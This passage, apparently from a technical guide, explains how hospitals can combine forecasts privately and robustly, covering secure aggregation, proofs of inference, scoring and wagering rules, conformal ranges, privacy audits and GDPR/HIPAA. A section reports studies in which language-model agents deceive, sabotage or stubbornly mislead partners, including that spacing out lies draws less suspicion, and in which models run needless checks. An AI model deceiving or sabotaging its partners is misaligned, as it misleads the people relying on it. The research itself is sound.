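All these rules assume that somebody can compare the answers. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) notes that researchers define and analyse Krum and the trimmed mean for a coordinator that sees every contribution. CaPC and FedSEI are designed to prevent a coordinator from seeing every contribution. Secrecy can also make cheating easier. In a secret-shared vote, hospital B could add 3 to its share of the count for "not readmitted", and nobody would notice the extra votes unless the protocol checks the shares.

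The hospitals can run the trimming inside the encrypted computation. Trimming requires comparisons, which are slow under secret sharing, but nine are enough to sort five numbers, whereas running a neural network takes thousands. For groups of this size, trimming therefore adds little to the time needed to run the models.

For large groups, *Giskard* (2026) finds the median by counting. If the answers are 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0, the parties first count how many are at or below 0.5. Only one is, so the median is above 0.5. All five are at or below 0.75 and three are at or below 0.625, so the median is at most 0.625. Seven counts locate it to within 0.01. For each count, each party compares its own answer privately and contributes a 0 or a 1 to an encrypted sum. The protocol checks that every contribution is 0 or 1, so a dishonest party can shift a count by at most one.

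Counting works only if each party knows its own answer. In CaPC, B doesn't know its answer, because A's query is encrypted and B can't read its own model's scores. Hospitals that want to hide the query therefore have to do the comparisons under encryption. The counts also reveal something about the answers, so Giskard adds noise to them, but that noise would swamp a count of five.

A careless shortcut for computing the trimmed mean can leak more information. The trimmed mean is the total minus the highest and lowest answers, divided by the number of answers left, here (2.5 − 0.70 − 0)/3 = 0.60. A group could compute the total secretly and reveal only the highest and lowest answers. *When Is Distributed Nonlinear Aggregation Private?* (2026) calculates that such a method gives away those extreme values in addition to the average. The most exposed hospitals would be those that differ most from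 the rest, including honest specialists.

Fully encrypted trimming avoids this leak, but then A never learns which answer it dropped, so E's broken model could go unrepaired for months and keep returning 90 days.

### Proving where an answer came from

The group can ask each hospital to prove that it ran the agreed model, instead of looking for outliers. B first publishes a *commitment*, a short code that fixes its parameters without revealing them. It then sends a *zero-knowledge proof* with each answer, which shows that the committed model gave this answer to this query and reveals nothing else about the parameters. According to *NanoZK* (2026), such proofs guard against a provider that swaps the model, rounds its parameters without notice or invents the output. The proofs don't hide the query from B, which runs its model on A's unencrypted record.

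*zkComposer* (2026) points out that producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that none of the four vendors it studied offers such proofs, and judged that they still take too much computation for the largest models. Researchers have demonstrated them on small models, and a length-of-stay formula with two multiplications and two additions is smaller than any of those.

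*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares two kinds of check that take less computation. In an *optimistic* scheme, everyone accepts an answer unless somebody disputes it within a set period, so A has to wait. In a *statistical* proof, B commits to all the intermediate values of its network. The checker picks one output value at random and follows it back layer by layer, checking the arithmetic at each step. This catches a substituted model because its intermediate values differ from those of the committed one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol of this type that accepts approximately correct answers, which is enough for a forecast in days.

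None of these checks shows that the committed model is accurate. A competitor can commit to a bad model and honestly prove every answer from it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a scheme by Kang and colleagues for checking accuracy. The provider commits to a model, the client commits to a set of test cases, and both pay a deposit. The client then reveals the cases, and the provider forfeits its deposit unless it proves that its model reaches the promised accuracy. Among hospitals, the test cases would be A's past patients, so A would have to show B their records.

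### Paying for accurate answers

If the hospitals eventually learn the outcome, they can make honesty pay. Suppose B believes that A's patient has a 0.7 chance of returning, and its fee falls with its squared error. If B reports 0.7, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it exaggerates and reports 1, its expected loss is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. In general, a party that believes $q$ and reports $r$ expects to lose

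$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2,$$

which is smallest when $r = q$. A score under which the honest report is always the single best choice is *strictly proper*, and this one is the *Brier score*. Other reasonable-looking scores fail the test. Under absolute error, B would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 by reporting 1.

The others must trust whoever reports the outcome. After 30 days, A knows whether its patient came back, but it may miss a patient who went to another hospital. A also pays the fees, so it could gain by misreporting.

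A proper score also makes honesty B's best choice only if B cares about nothing except the fee. Suppose the fee falls by €100 times the squared error. If B believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 1 instead costs it €9 on average. If B gains more than €9 when A misjudges the patient, it has an incentive to lie.

### Competitors and free riders

Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, study parties that benefit from having a good estimate themselves and from the others having bad ones. In their simplest case, every party sends a number to a server, which returns the average. A party can lie about its number and still work out the true average. If A sends 106.5 days instead of 6.5, the average of the five forecasts rises from 7 to 27. A can subtract 100/5 = 20 to recover the true average, while the others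 are left with 27. Under these conditions, parties that act in their own interest distort their numbers so much that cooperating becomes useless.

An answering hospital has even less reason to be careful, because it doesn't use the joint forecast for A's patient at all.

Dorner and colleagues propose side payments that penalise parties whose messages look manipulated, judging only by what the parties send. If everyone is honest, the payments cancel out on average, so honest parties lose nothing by joining. For a single round of averaging, the server can instead return noisier results to parties it suspects. In tests on handwritten characters and tweets, the payments made honesty worthwhile. This approach can achieve more than robust rules because competitors who respond to payments can stop cheating altogether. With worst-case attackers, part of the error depends on their share of the group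 and doesn't shrink however many parties join.

The payments build on *peer prediction*, which rewards an answer for how well it helps to predict other people's answers, so nobody has to know the outcome. Dorner and colleagues cite mixed evidence for it. In one study, it elicited forecasts about as accurate as those elicited by scoring against the truth, but in another, human raters settled on dishonest strategies. It also works poorly for the hospitals in the cases where they most need each other, because a specialist who is right when the others are wrong looks dishonest.

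A *free rider* joins without doing the work. Suppose 15% of patients return, and D reports 0.15 for every patient without running a model. Its expected Brier loss is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. A useful model that correctly gives half of the patients a risk of 5% and the other half 25% has an expected loss of 0.1175, which is only slightly lower. Paying by the raw score would therefore pay D almost as much as a hospital that does the work, and FedSEI's equal shares would pay both the same. The hospitals should pay only for improvement over a forecast that anyone could make.

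### Letting parties bet on their answers

Wagering applies the same idea to weights. In the method by Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, each language model sends a prediction and a wager, and the wagers become the weights in the joint prediction. Once the outcome is known, model $i$ receives

$$w_i\,(s_i - b_i - c\,w_i),$$

where $w_i$ is its wager, $s_i$ its score, $b_i$ a baseline that depends only on the other models' predictions and wagers, and $c$ a constant that makes large wagers expensive. Since a model's own prediction affects only $s_i$, a proper score makes the honest prediction the best one, whatever the others do. If the model expects to beat the baseline by $a$, its best wager is $a/(2c)$, and if it expects to do worse, its best wager is zero. With $c$ = 0.05 and an expected lead of 0.1, it should wager 1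 and can expect to earn 0.05. A party can still claim too much weight, as C did with its self-trust, but now it has to pay for the claim.

The new wagering rule removes two weaknesses of an older one. Under the older rule, the best wager is always either nothing or the maximum, which makes the weights crude, and honesty is guaranteed only if participants don't change their minds when they see each other's reports. However, under the new rule the total paid out can differ from the total wagered. With scores between 0 and 1 and $c$ = 0.05, the organiser could lose up to 5 on a single question.

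One version of the rule, which sets the baseline to the average of the other models' scores, also rewards free riders. Suppose B reports 0.5 and C reports 0.9, with equal wagers, and D, which has no model, sees both and reports their average, 0.7. If the patient returns, D's loss is 0.09 and the others' average loss is 0.13. If not, D's loss is 0.49 and the others' average is 0.53. D beats the baseline by 0.04 either way. The second version sets the baseline to the score of the others' average prediction, so D would gain nothing. Parties could also seal their predictions until everyone has sent one. A drawback of the second version is that a model's payout can rise when a competitor's prediction improves.

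In the tests, each model learned how much to wager from its own internal state and its past payouts. When one of four copies of a medical model received the research abstract that a question was about, a plain average was right 71.7% of the time and the wagering method 87.0%. A central method with access to all the models' internal states reached 87.8%. On medical exam questions, four different models scored 76.5% with a plain average and 81.2% with wagers, against 79.8% for the best single model. The models always sent their real predictions, so these results show that wagers make good weights, but only the proof supports the claim that wagering encourages honesty.

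### Language models that judge their partners

A hospital may let a language model decide whose answers to use. Several 2026 studies tested how well models do this, and most found that models are better at noticing unreliable partners than at responding to them sensibly.

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions with the help of two partners and a record of the partners' earlier answers. One model solved 64.9% of a set of maths problems alone and 73.0% with this help, but only 5.4% when both partners were wrong. The models made little use of the record, so Zhou and colleagues split the task. The model first judges the partners from the record alone, before seeing the new question and their answers. On one test with three deceptive partners and one reliable one, this raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 87.8%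 to 98.9%. It also made the model dependent on the record, and its performance fell by more than 40% when the reliable partner started giving wrong answers.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how seldom a model pays to check a partner's work. Four agents each knew one part of a password, and could escape only if one of them entered all four parts correctly. Checking cost a coin, a wrong password was fatal, and if nobody tried, the game eliminated an agent at random. When one partner was always right, four of the six models made 60% to 85% fewer checks, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. After that partner failed twice, Opus made 2.5 checks, still far fewer than with a partner it had no record of. Two failures in a row also raised suspicion for much longer than two failures far apart, so a dishonest party could attract less suspicion by spacing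 out its lies. Constant checking was no safer, as the model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with an unreliable partner, almost always because it waited too long.

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a stubborn agent can mislead a group. It uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which extends DeGroot's averaging model with a term for each agent's attachment to its first opinion. In this model, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually brings all the others to its view if they are willing to adjust. In the hospitals' consensus method, C could do this by repeating 9 days in every round. In tests with six language-model agents, one was told to defend a wrong answer for ten rounds. It changed 65% of the others' initially correct answers when all messages went through it, 33% when everyone talked to everyone, and 24%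 when it could reach the others only through a central agent. The researchers' defence regularly asks the agents questions with known answers and lowers the weight of those that fail, which again requires labelled cases.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate a series of deals while one secretly tried to prevent agreement. The others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this raised the rate of agreement only when the agents also received instructions on how to use their trust scores. The increase was up to 23 percentage points.

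Some models check too much even when they know the costs. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with exact rules, so the best decision at every step could be calculated. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of them. In the 32 scenarios where the best first step was not to test a partner, Claude Sonnet 5 tested anyway in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 needless tests across all models, 61 would have been useless even if they had been free. Telling the models the exact probabilities corrected some mistakes but caused new ones. When the answers are numbers, a hospital can avoid these problems by combining them with a fixed rule such as the median.

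## Checking a joint system before and during use

Before doctors rely on the joint system, someone at each hospital has to approve it without seeing the other hospitals' records. Each hospital can run most of the checks on its own patients, and the group only has to add up a few totals.

### Whether every hospital gains

Hospital A gathers records of discharged patients that were not used to train its model or set trust weights. It runs them through the joint system and compares the system's errors with those of its own model. Recent records are best because they are most like those of future patients. If the system adds noise to every answer, these test queries also use up privacy budget.

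Suppose A tests readmission forecasts on 500 patients. The joint system corrects 40 of the mistakes A's model makes and adds 25 new ones, so the error rate falls by 15/500, or 3 percentage points. The standard error of this change is about √(40 + 25)/500, or 1.6 points, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a fall of 6 points. To confirm an improvement of 1 point, A would need about 5,000 patients.

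A small hospital may not have that many, but the five together might. They can add up their counts without revealing any single one through *pairwise masking*, which Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann describe. Every two hospitals agree on a secret random number. One adds it to its count, the other subtracts it, and a server adds up the results. Suppose A and B agree on 417. A, where the system corrected 40 mistakes, sends 40 + 417 = 457. B, where it corrected 31, sends 31 − 417 = −386. The two numbers add up to 71, the correct total. With five hospitals, each count carries four masks, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as in secret sharing.

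A joint system can lower the average error rate across sites while raising it at one of them. Suppose the error rate changes by −2 percentage points at sites A, B and C, −1 at E and +3 at D. The average change across the five sites is −0.8 points. But if D treats 6,000 patients and the others treat 1,000 each, the error rate over all 10,000 patients rises by 1.1 points.

D can see its own result, so it can keep using its own model without explaining why. To count the hospitals that are worse off, the group can compute a second masked total, to which each hospital contributes 1 if it is worse off and 0 if it isn't. D may gain on some kinds of patient while losing overall, but it should choose which kinds to check before it looks at the results, because among 20 groups of patients, one will often seem to gain by chance.

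### Ranges that hold at a chosen rate

A doctor also needs to know how far off a single forecast could be. The jackknife error bars show only how much a forecast depends on one hospital. *Conformal prediction* turns any forecast into a range, or a set of labels, that contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance.

To get a range that contains the true value 90% of the time, A calculates how many days the joint forecast missed by for each of 99 held-out patients and sorts the misses. If the 90th smallest is 3.1 days, the forecast of 6.5 days becomes a range of 3.4 to 9.6 days. The only assumption is that the new patient is like the 99. The new patient's miss is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is among the 90 smallest 90% of the time. This works even if the models are bad, but the ranges will be wide. With $n$ held-out patients and an accepted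 error rate of α, A uses the miss at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

The 90% is an average over all the groups of 99 patients that A might have drawn. For any one group, the true rate will typically be between 87% and 93%, or between 89% and 91% if the group has 999 patients.

Spjuth, Carlsson and Gauraha (2018), in *Aggregating Predictions on Multiple Non-disclosed Datasets using Conformal Prediction*, extended the method to several parties that predict labels. For each possible label, a hospital calculates a *p-value*, which is roughly the share of its own patients with that label who look at least as unusual as the new patient would. The hospitals send these numbers to one place, which averages them and keeps every label whose average exceeds α. Suppose α is 0.1:

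| Label | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Not readmitted | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The joint set contains only "readmitted", whereas B alone would have predicted "not readmitted". When a set contains both labels, the data don't determine which one is correct.

Spjuth and colleagues tested averaging the parties' p-values on five public datasets, each split at random between two, four or six parties. Pooling the data gave clearly sharper predictions, though the difference was small in absolute terms. The averaged p-values were not significantly sharper than those of a single small party, but they varied less with four or more parties. This modest result came from random splits, which favour the method by making the parties' data alike. Each hospital also has to retrain its model for every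 new patient.

Averaging also distorts the error rate. If five p-values were independent, their average would fall below 0.1 only 0.03% of the time, instead of 10%, because five low numbers rarely occur together. This makes the sets larger than necessary. Spjuth and colleagues also found fewer errors than the chosen rate allows, at all error rates up to 50%. They regard this as harmless in practice, but a doctor who asks for 90% and gets sets that are right 99% of the time will see "could be either" too often. With some kinds of dependence between the p-values, the error rate can instead be as much as twice the one chosen.

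Newer methods pool the hospitals' calibration results, and their guarantees depend on how they treat differences between hospitals. Many treat the next patient as a random draw from the whole group. In the theory behind *FedCF* (2025), hospital $k$ has weight $(n_k+1)/(N+K)$, where $n_k$ is its number of calibration records, $N$ the total and $K$ the number of hospitals. If A has 99 records and the other four hospitals have 999 each, A's weight is 100/4,100, or 2.4%. The ranges could then miss every patient at A and still cover 90% of patients overall, as long as they covered just over 92% of patients elsewhere.

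Several recent methods address this:

- *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) reports that methods which assume similar data can miss their target badly when the mix of patients differs. It corrects the ranges for each party separately, including for how much the true rate varies from one set of calibration patients to the next.
- Wen, Simeone and Xing (2026), in *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee*, give guarantees for groups chosen beforehand, which may overlap, such as "patients at A" and "patients over 80". Each hospital sends only a compact summary of its calibration results.
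- *FedCF* bounds the gap in coverage between groups. To get useful sets, each combination of group and label needs at least $2K/c$ records across all the hospitals, where $c$ sets how large a gap to allow. For five hospitals and a gap of 5 points, that is 200.

Guaranteeing coverage for each group is worth the extra trouble because overall coverage then holds even if the mix of groups changes. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) points out that ranges that cover 90% of patients in every group also cover 90% of any mixture of those groups.

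It is simpler for a hospital with enough discharged patients to calibrate the joint forecast on its own patients, as in the example with 99. The guarantee then holds at that hospital whatever the other hospitals' patients are like. Pooling is for kinds of patient that a hospital rarely sees. With fewer than nine such patients, hospital A can't calculate a 90% range at all.

### Planted records and insider attacks

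When an attack on the system fails, the system may be safe or the attack may be weak. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that testers should validate attack tests the way laboratories validate measuring instruments. For example, a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand will raise about one flag on 1,000 training records even if nothing leaks, so a leak that affects a few people could easily go unnoticed. The tester should state the smallest leak the test can detect, whether it tends to over- or underestimate leakage, and how uncertain the result is.

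A hospital can check its differential privacy claim by planting invented records in its training data. Hospital C invents 1,000 patients and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include them. A tester who doesn't know the outcome attacks the trained model and flags the records that seem to have been included. Suppose the tester flags 105 and is right about 100 of them. If C had claimed ε = 1, with a tiny δ, the tester could be right about at most 73% of them on average, or about 77. A result of 100 contradicts the claim, so either the calculation or the software is wrong. C then trains its real model without the invented patients, because the test concerns the training procedure.

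If the tester looks for 100 planted records and finds none, the same attack could still find up to 3% of such records. C should make some of the invented patients unusual and report their results separately, because an average over all records would hide the most exposed ones.

The tester should have everything that a participating hospital has, including data on similar patients, the hospital's own answers to subtract from the joint one, and the answers of any hospital willing to collude. Brännvall and colleagues recommend giving the tester the same form of answer that real users get, but sometimes allowing more queries than one user may send, because an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. They also want the testers to be independent of whoever decides on the release, and suggest that the parties in supervised projects could agree on the attacks and pass marks beforehand.

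The depth of testing can depend on the risk. Brännvall and colleagues describe a scenario in which a hospital argues that a simple formula trained on several thousand patients needs no attack test, because it fits new patients as well as the ones it was trained on. They leave open whether that is enough. An attack test on the length-of-stay formulas takes little work, so the hospitals may as well run one.

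### Questions to ask about a claimed ε

The value of ε alone isn't enough to judge a privacy claim from a supplier or another hospital. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the US standards institute's guide to such claims. In the 2023 draft, Near and Darais warned that two guarantees with the same ε are not directly comparable if δ or the protected unit differs. *We Need a Standard* (2025), which collected experts' views, says a claim should also state the method, the deployment and the results of empirical tests.

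| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does ε protect one record, one patient or one hospital? | A patient with five admissions and ε = 0.5 per record has a total ε of 2.5. |
| What is δ? | With 5,000 patients and δ = 1/1,000, a system could publish about five complete records and still meet the definition. |
| How many answers does ε cover? | For noisy votes with σ = 40, ε is 0.19 for one answer and 4.7 for 550. |
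| Who adds the noise, and who sees the result before that? | The limit doesn't apply to anyone who sees the votes without noise. |
| Did anyone test the software? | A programming error can remove the protection without changing the stated ε. |

The guarantee covers only what the system releases. Near and Darais point out that it does not protect patients if someone steals C's original records. There is also no official threshold for a good ε. Gary Howarth of NIST, who co-wrote the guide, says that organisations have to weigh privacy against usefulness in each case, and that small groups may need more noise because they stand out.

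### Keeping records while the system runs

For noisy votes, the hospitals should log every answer with its date, the asker, the hospitals that took part and the amount of noise. The log has to contain σ and the number of answers so that the total ε can be calculated properly, because adding up the ε of each answer gives far too high a total. At σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a budget of ε = 2 covers 108 answers, but adding up their separate values of 0.19 gives about 20.

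If noise is added during training rather than to the answers, answering queries causes no further privacy loss, but training each new version of the model on the same records does. A patient whose record is used in five yearly versions, each with ε = 1, may have a total ε of 5.

Models also go out of date. A's 90% ranges should miss about 10 of the next 100 discharged patients. If A calibrated them on about 1,000 patients, chance alone would produce 17 or more misses in roughly one check out of 40, so A should investigate if it sees that many. A's patients or discharge policy may have changed, or another hospital may have changed its model. To tell these apart, A can send the same invented cases to the system every month. If the answers change, a model has changed. Recalibrating on recent patients brings the miss rate back to about 10%, but if the ranges become much wider, A should compare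 the system with its own model again.

When a hospital joins, the joint forecast changes for everyone, so the other hospitals have to repeat the comparison and the calibration. Admitting several hospitals on the same day makes it harder for anyone to work out a newcomer's answer by subtraction.

Brännvall and colleagues note that when a hospital leaves a joint system, those who received its answers still have them and can apply a stronger attack years later. A single patient's request for deletion raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

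| What is left behind | If C leaves | If one of C's patients asks for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| C's model | C switches off access | C retrains without the record |
| C's stored answers | The others delete them, and C has to trust that they do | The others can replace them with answers from the new model |
| Models trained on C's answers | Their owners retrain without those answers | Their owners retrain on new answers, if deletion has to be complete |
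| Trust weights and calibration | The others recalculate them | The others recalculate them at the next update |

Retraining without one record, called *exact unlearning*, takes seconds for a length-of-stay formula but can take a great deal of computation for a large network. Faster approximate methods exist, but they need testing to check whether the person's influence is gone. Attack tests are most reliable over many records and are unlikely to detect the influence of just one. Nobody can repeat the tests once C has deleted the original data, so C should run them before deleting anything and keep the results.

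Deleting a record can itself reveal it. Suppose C's model contains the average stay of 100 patients with a rare disease, which is 6.0 days. C removes one patient and the average becomes 5.8. The total falls from 600 to 574.2 days, so the removed patient had stayed 25.8 days. C can avoid this by retraining at fixed dates, so that each update combines several deletions and new patients. EU law normally allows a month to respond to a request, so monthly retraining is probably frequent enough. Training with differential privacy limits each patient's influence from the start, but Brännvall and colleagues leave it to lawyers to decide whether that satisfies a duty to delete.

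### When a model or an answer is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people, not anonymous information. If C's model is anonymous, C can share it freely. Otherwise, C needs a legal basis to let others use it, and C's patients keep their rights over it.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues joint guidance for Europe's data-protection authorities, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the risk that someone extracts personal data directly from the model and the risk that someone obtains it through queries must both be insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities decide case by case and may expect less testing for an internal model than for a public one. Query-only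 access therefore helps but does not by itself make a model anonymous. A hospital that can't document its precautions may also fail its duty of accountability.

In *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered whether data can be personal for one holder but not for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors and sent them to the auditing firm Deloitte without their names. The Court held that such data is not always personal data for everyone, because the recipient may be unable to identify anyone. But the agency still had to tell people that their data might go to Deloitte, since that duty depends on what the agency knew when it collected the comments.

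The main change in 2026 is the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which applies this ruling in detail. The public could comment on the draft until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In one example, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute. Whether the records are personal data for the institute depends on what it could do with them.

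A's query, by contrast, serves to treat one particular patient, and the EDPB counts data clearly used for such a purpose as a simple case of non-anonymous data. If B runs its model on A's instructions, the EDPB also judges from A's position whether the data is anonymous, and A knows who the patient is. The hospitals should therefore treat unencrypted queries as personal data, and A should tell its patients where their records go.

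C's answer is also information about A's patient, but it doesn't necessarily reveal anything about C's past patients. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that uses old loan records to predict whether a new applicant will repay. The old data can remain anonymous when the bank uses a general pattern like this. The test is whether someone could draw the same conclusion about a past customer if that customer's records had not been in the data. Brännvall and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits how much difference those records can make, but that the draft doesn't mention it. They also know of no authority that has set an acceptable ε.

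Three other points in the draft affect the hospitals' agreements. A contract that forbids identifying patients or combining secret shares does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection. Two totals that are harmless separately can become personal data if subtracting one from the other gives one person's figure, as with the averages before and after a hospital joins. Anonymous data can also become personal data later as attacks improve, so the hospitals should repeat their assessment periodically.

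The wider law may also change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). In October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the present definition of personal data and adds standards for replacing names with codes (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations with the Parliament come next.

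Under the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a US hospital can make a record count as de-identified in two ways. It can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, exact dates and most locations smaller than a state, as long as it doesn't actually know that the rest could identify the patient. Or an expert can determine and document that the risk of identification is very small. A query that gives only an age of 70 and heart failure contains none of the listed identifiers, so it could count as de-identified under HIPAA, although it would probably be personal data in the EU.

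HIPAA also lets hospitals share identifiable records for treatment without the patient's authorisation. That probably covers a query about someone in A's care, but it is a poor fit for the past patients whose records A sends out to test other models, so A should remove the listed identifiers from those records. The list describes fields in a record, so it is little help in judging C's model. C would need the expert, who could use the results of the planted-record test as evidence. HIPAA gives patients no general right to have their records deleted.
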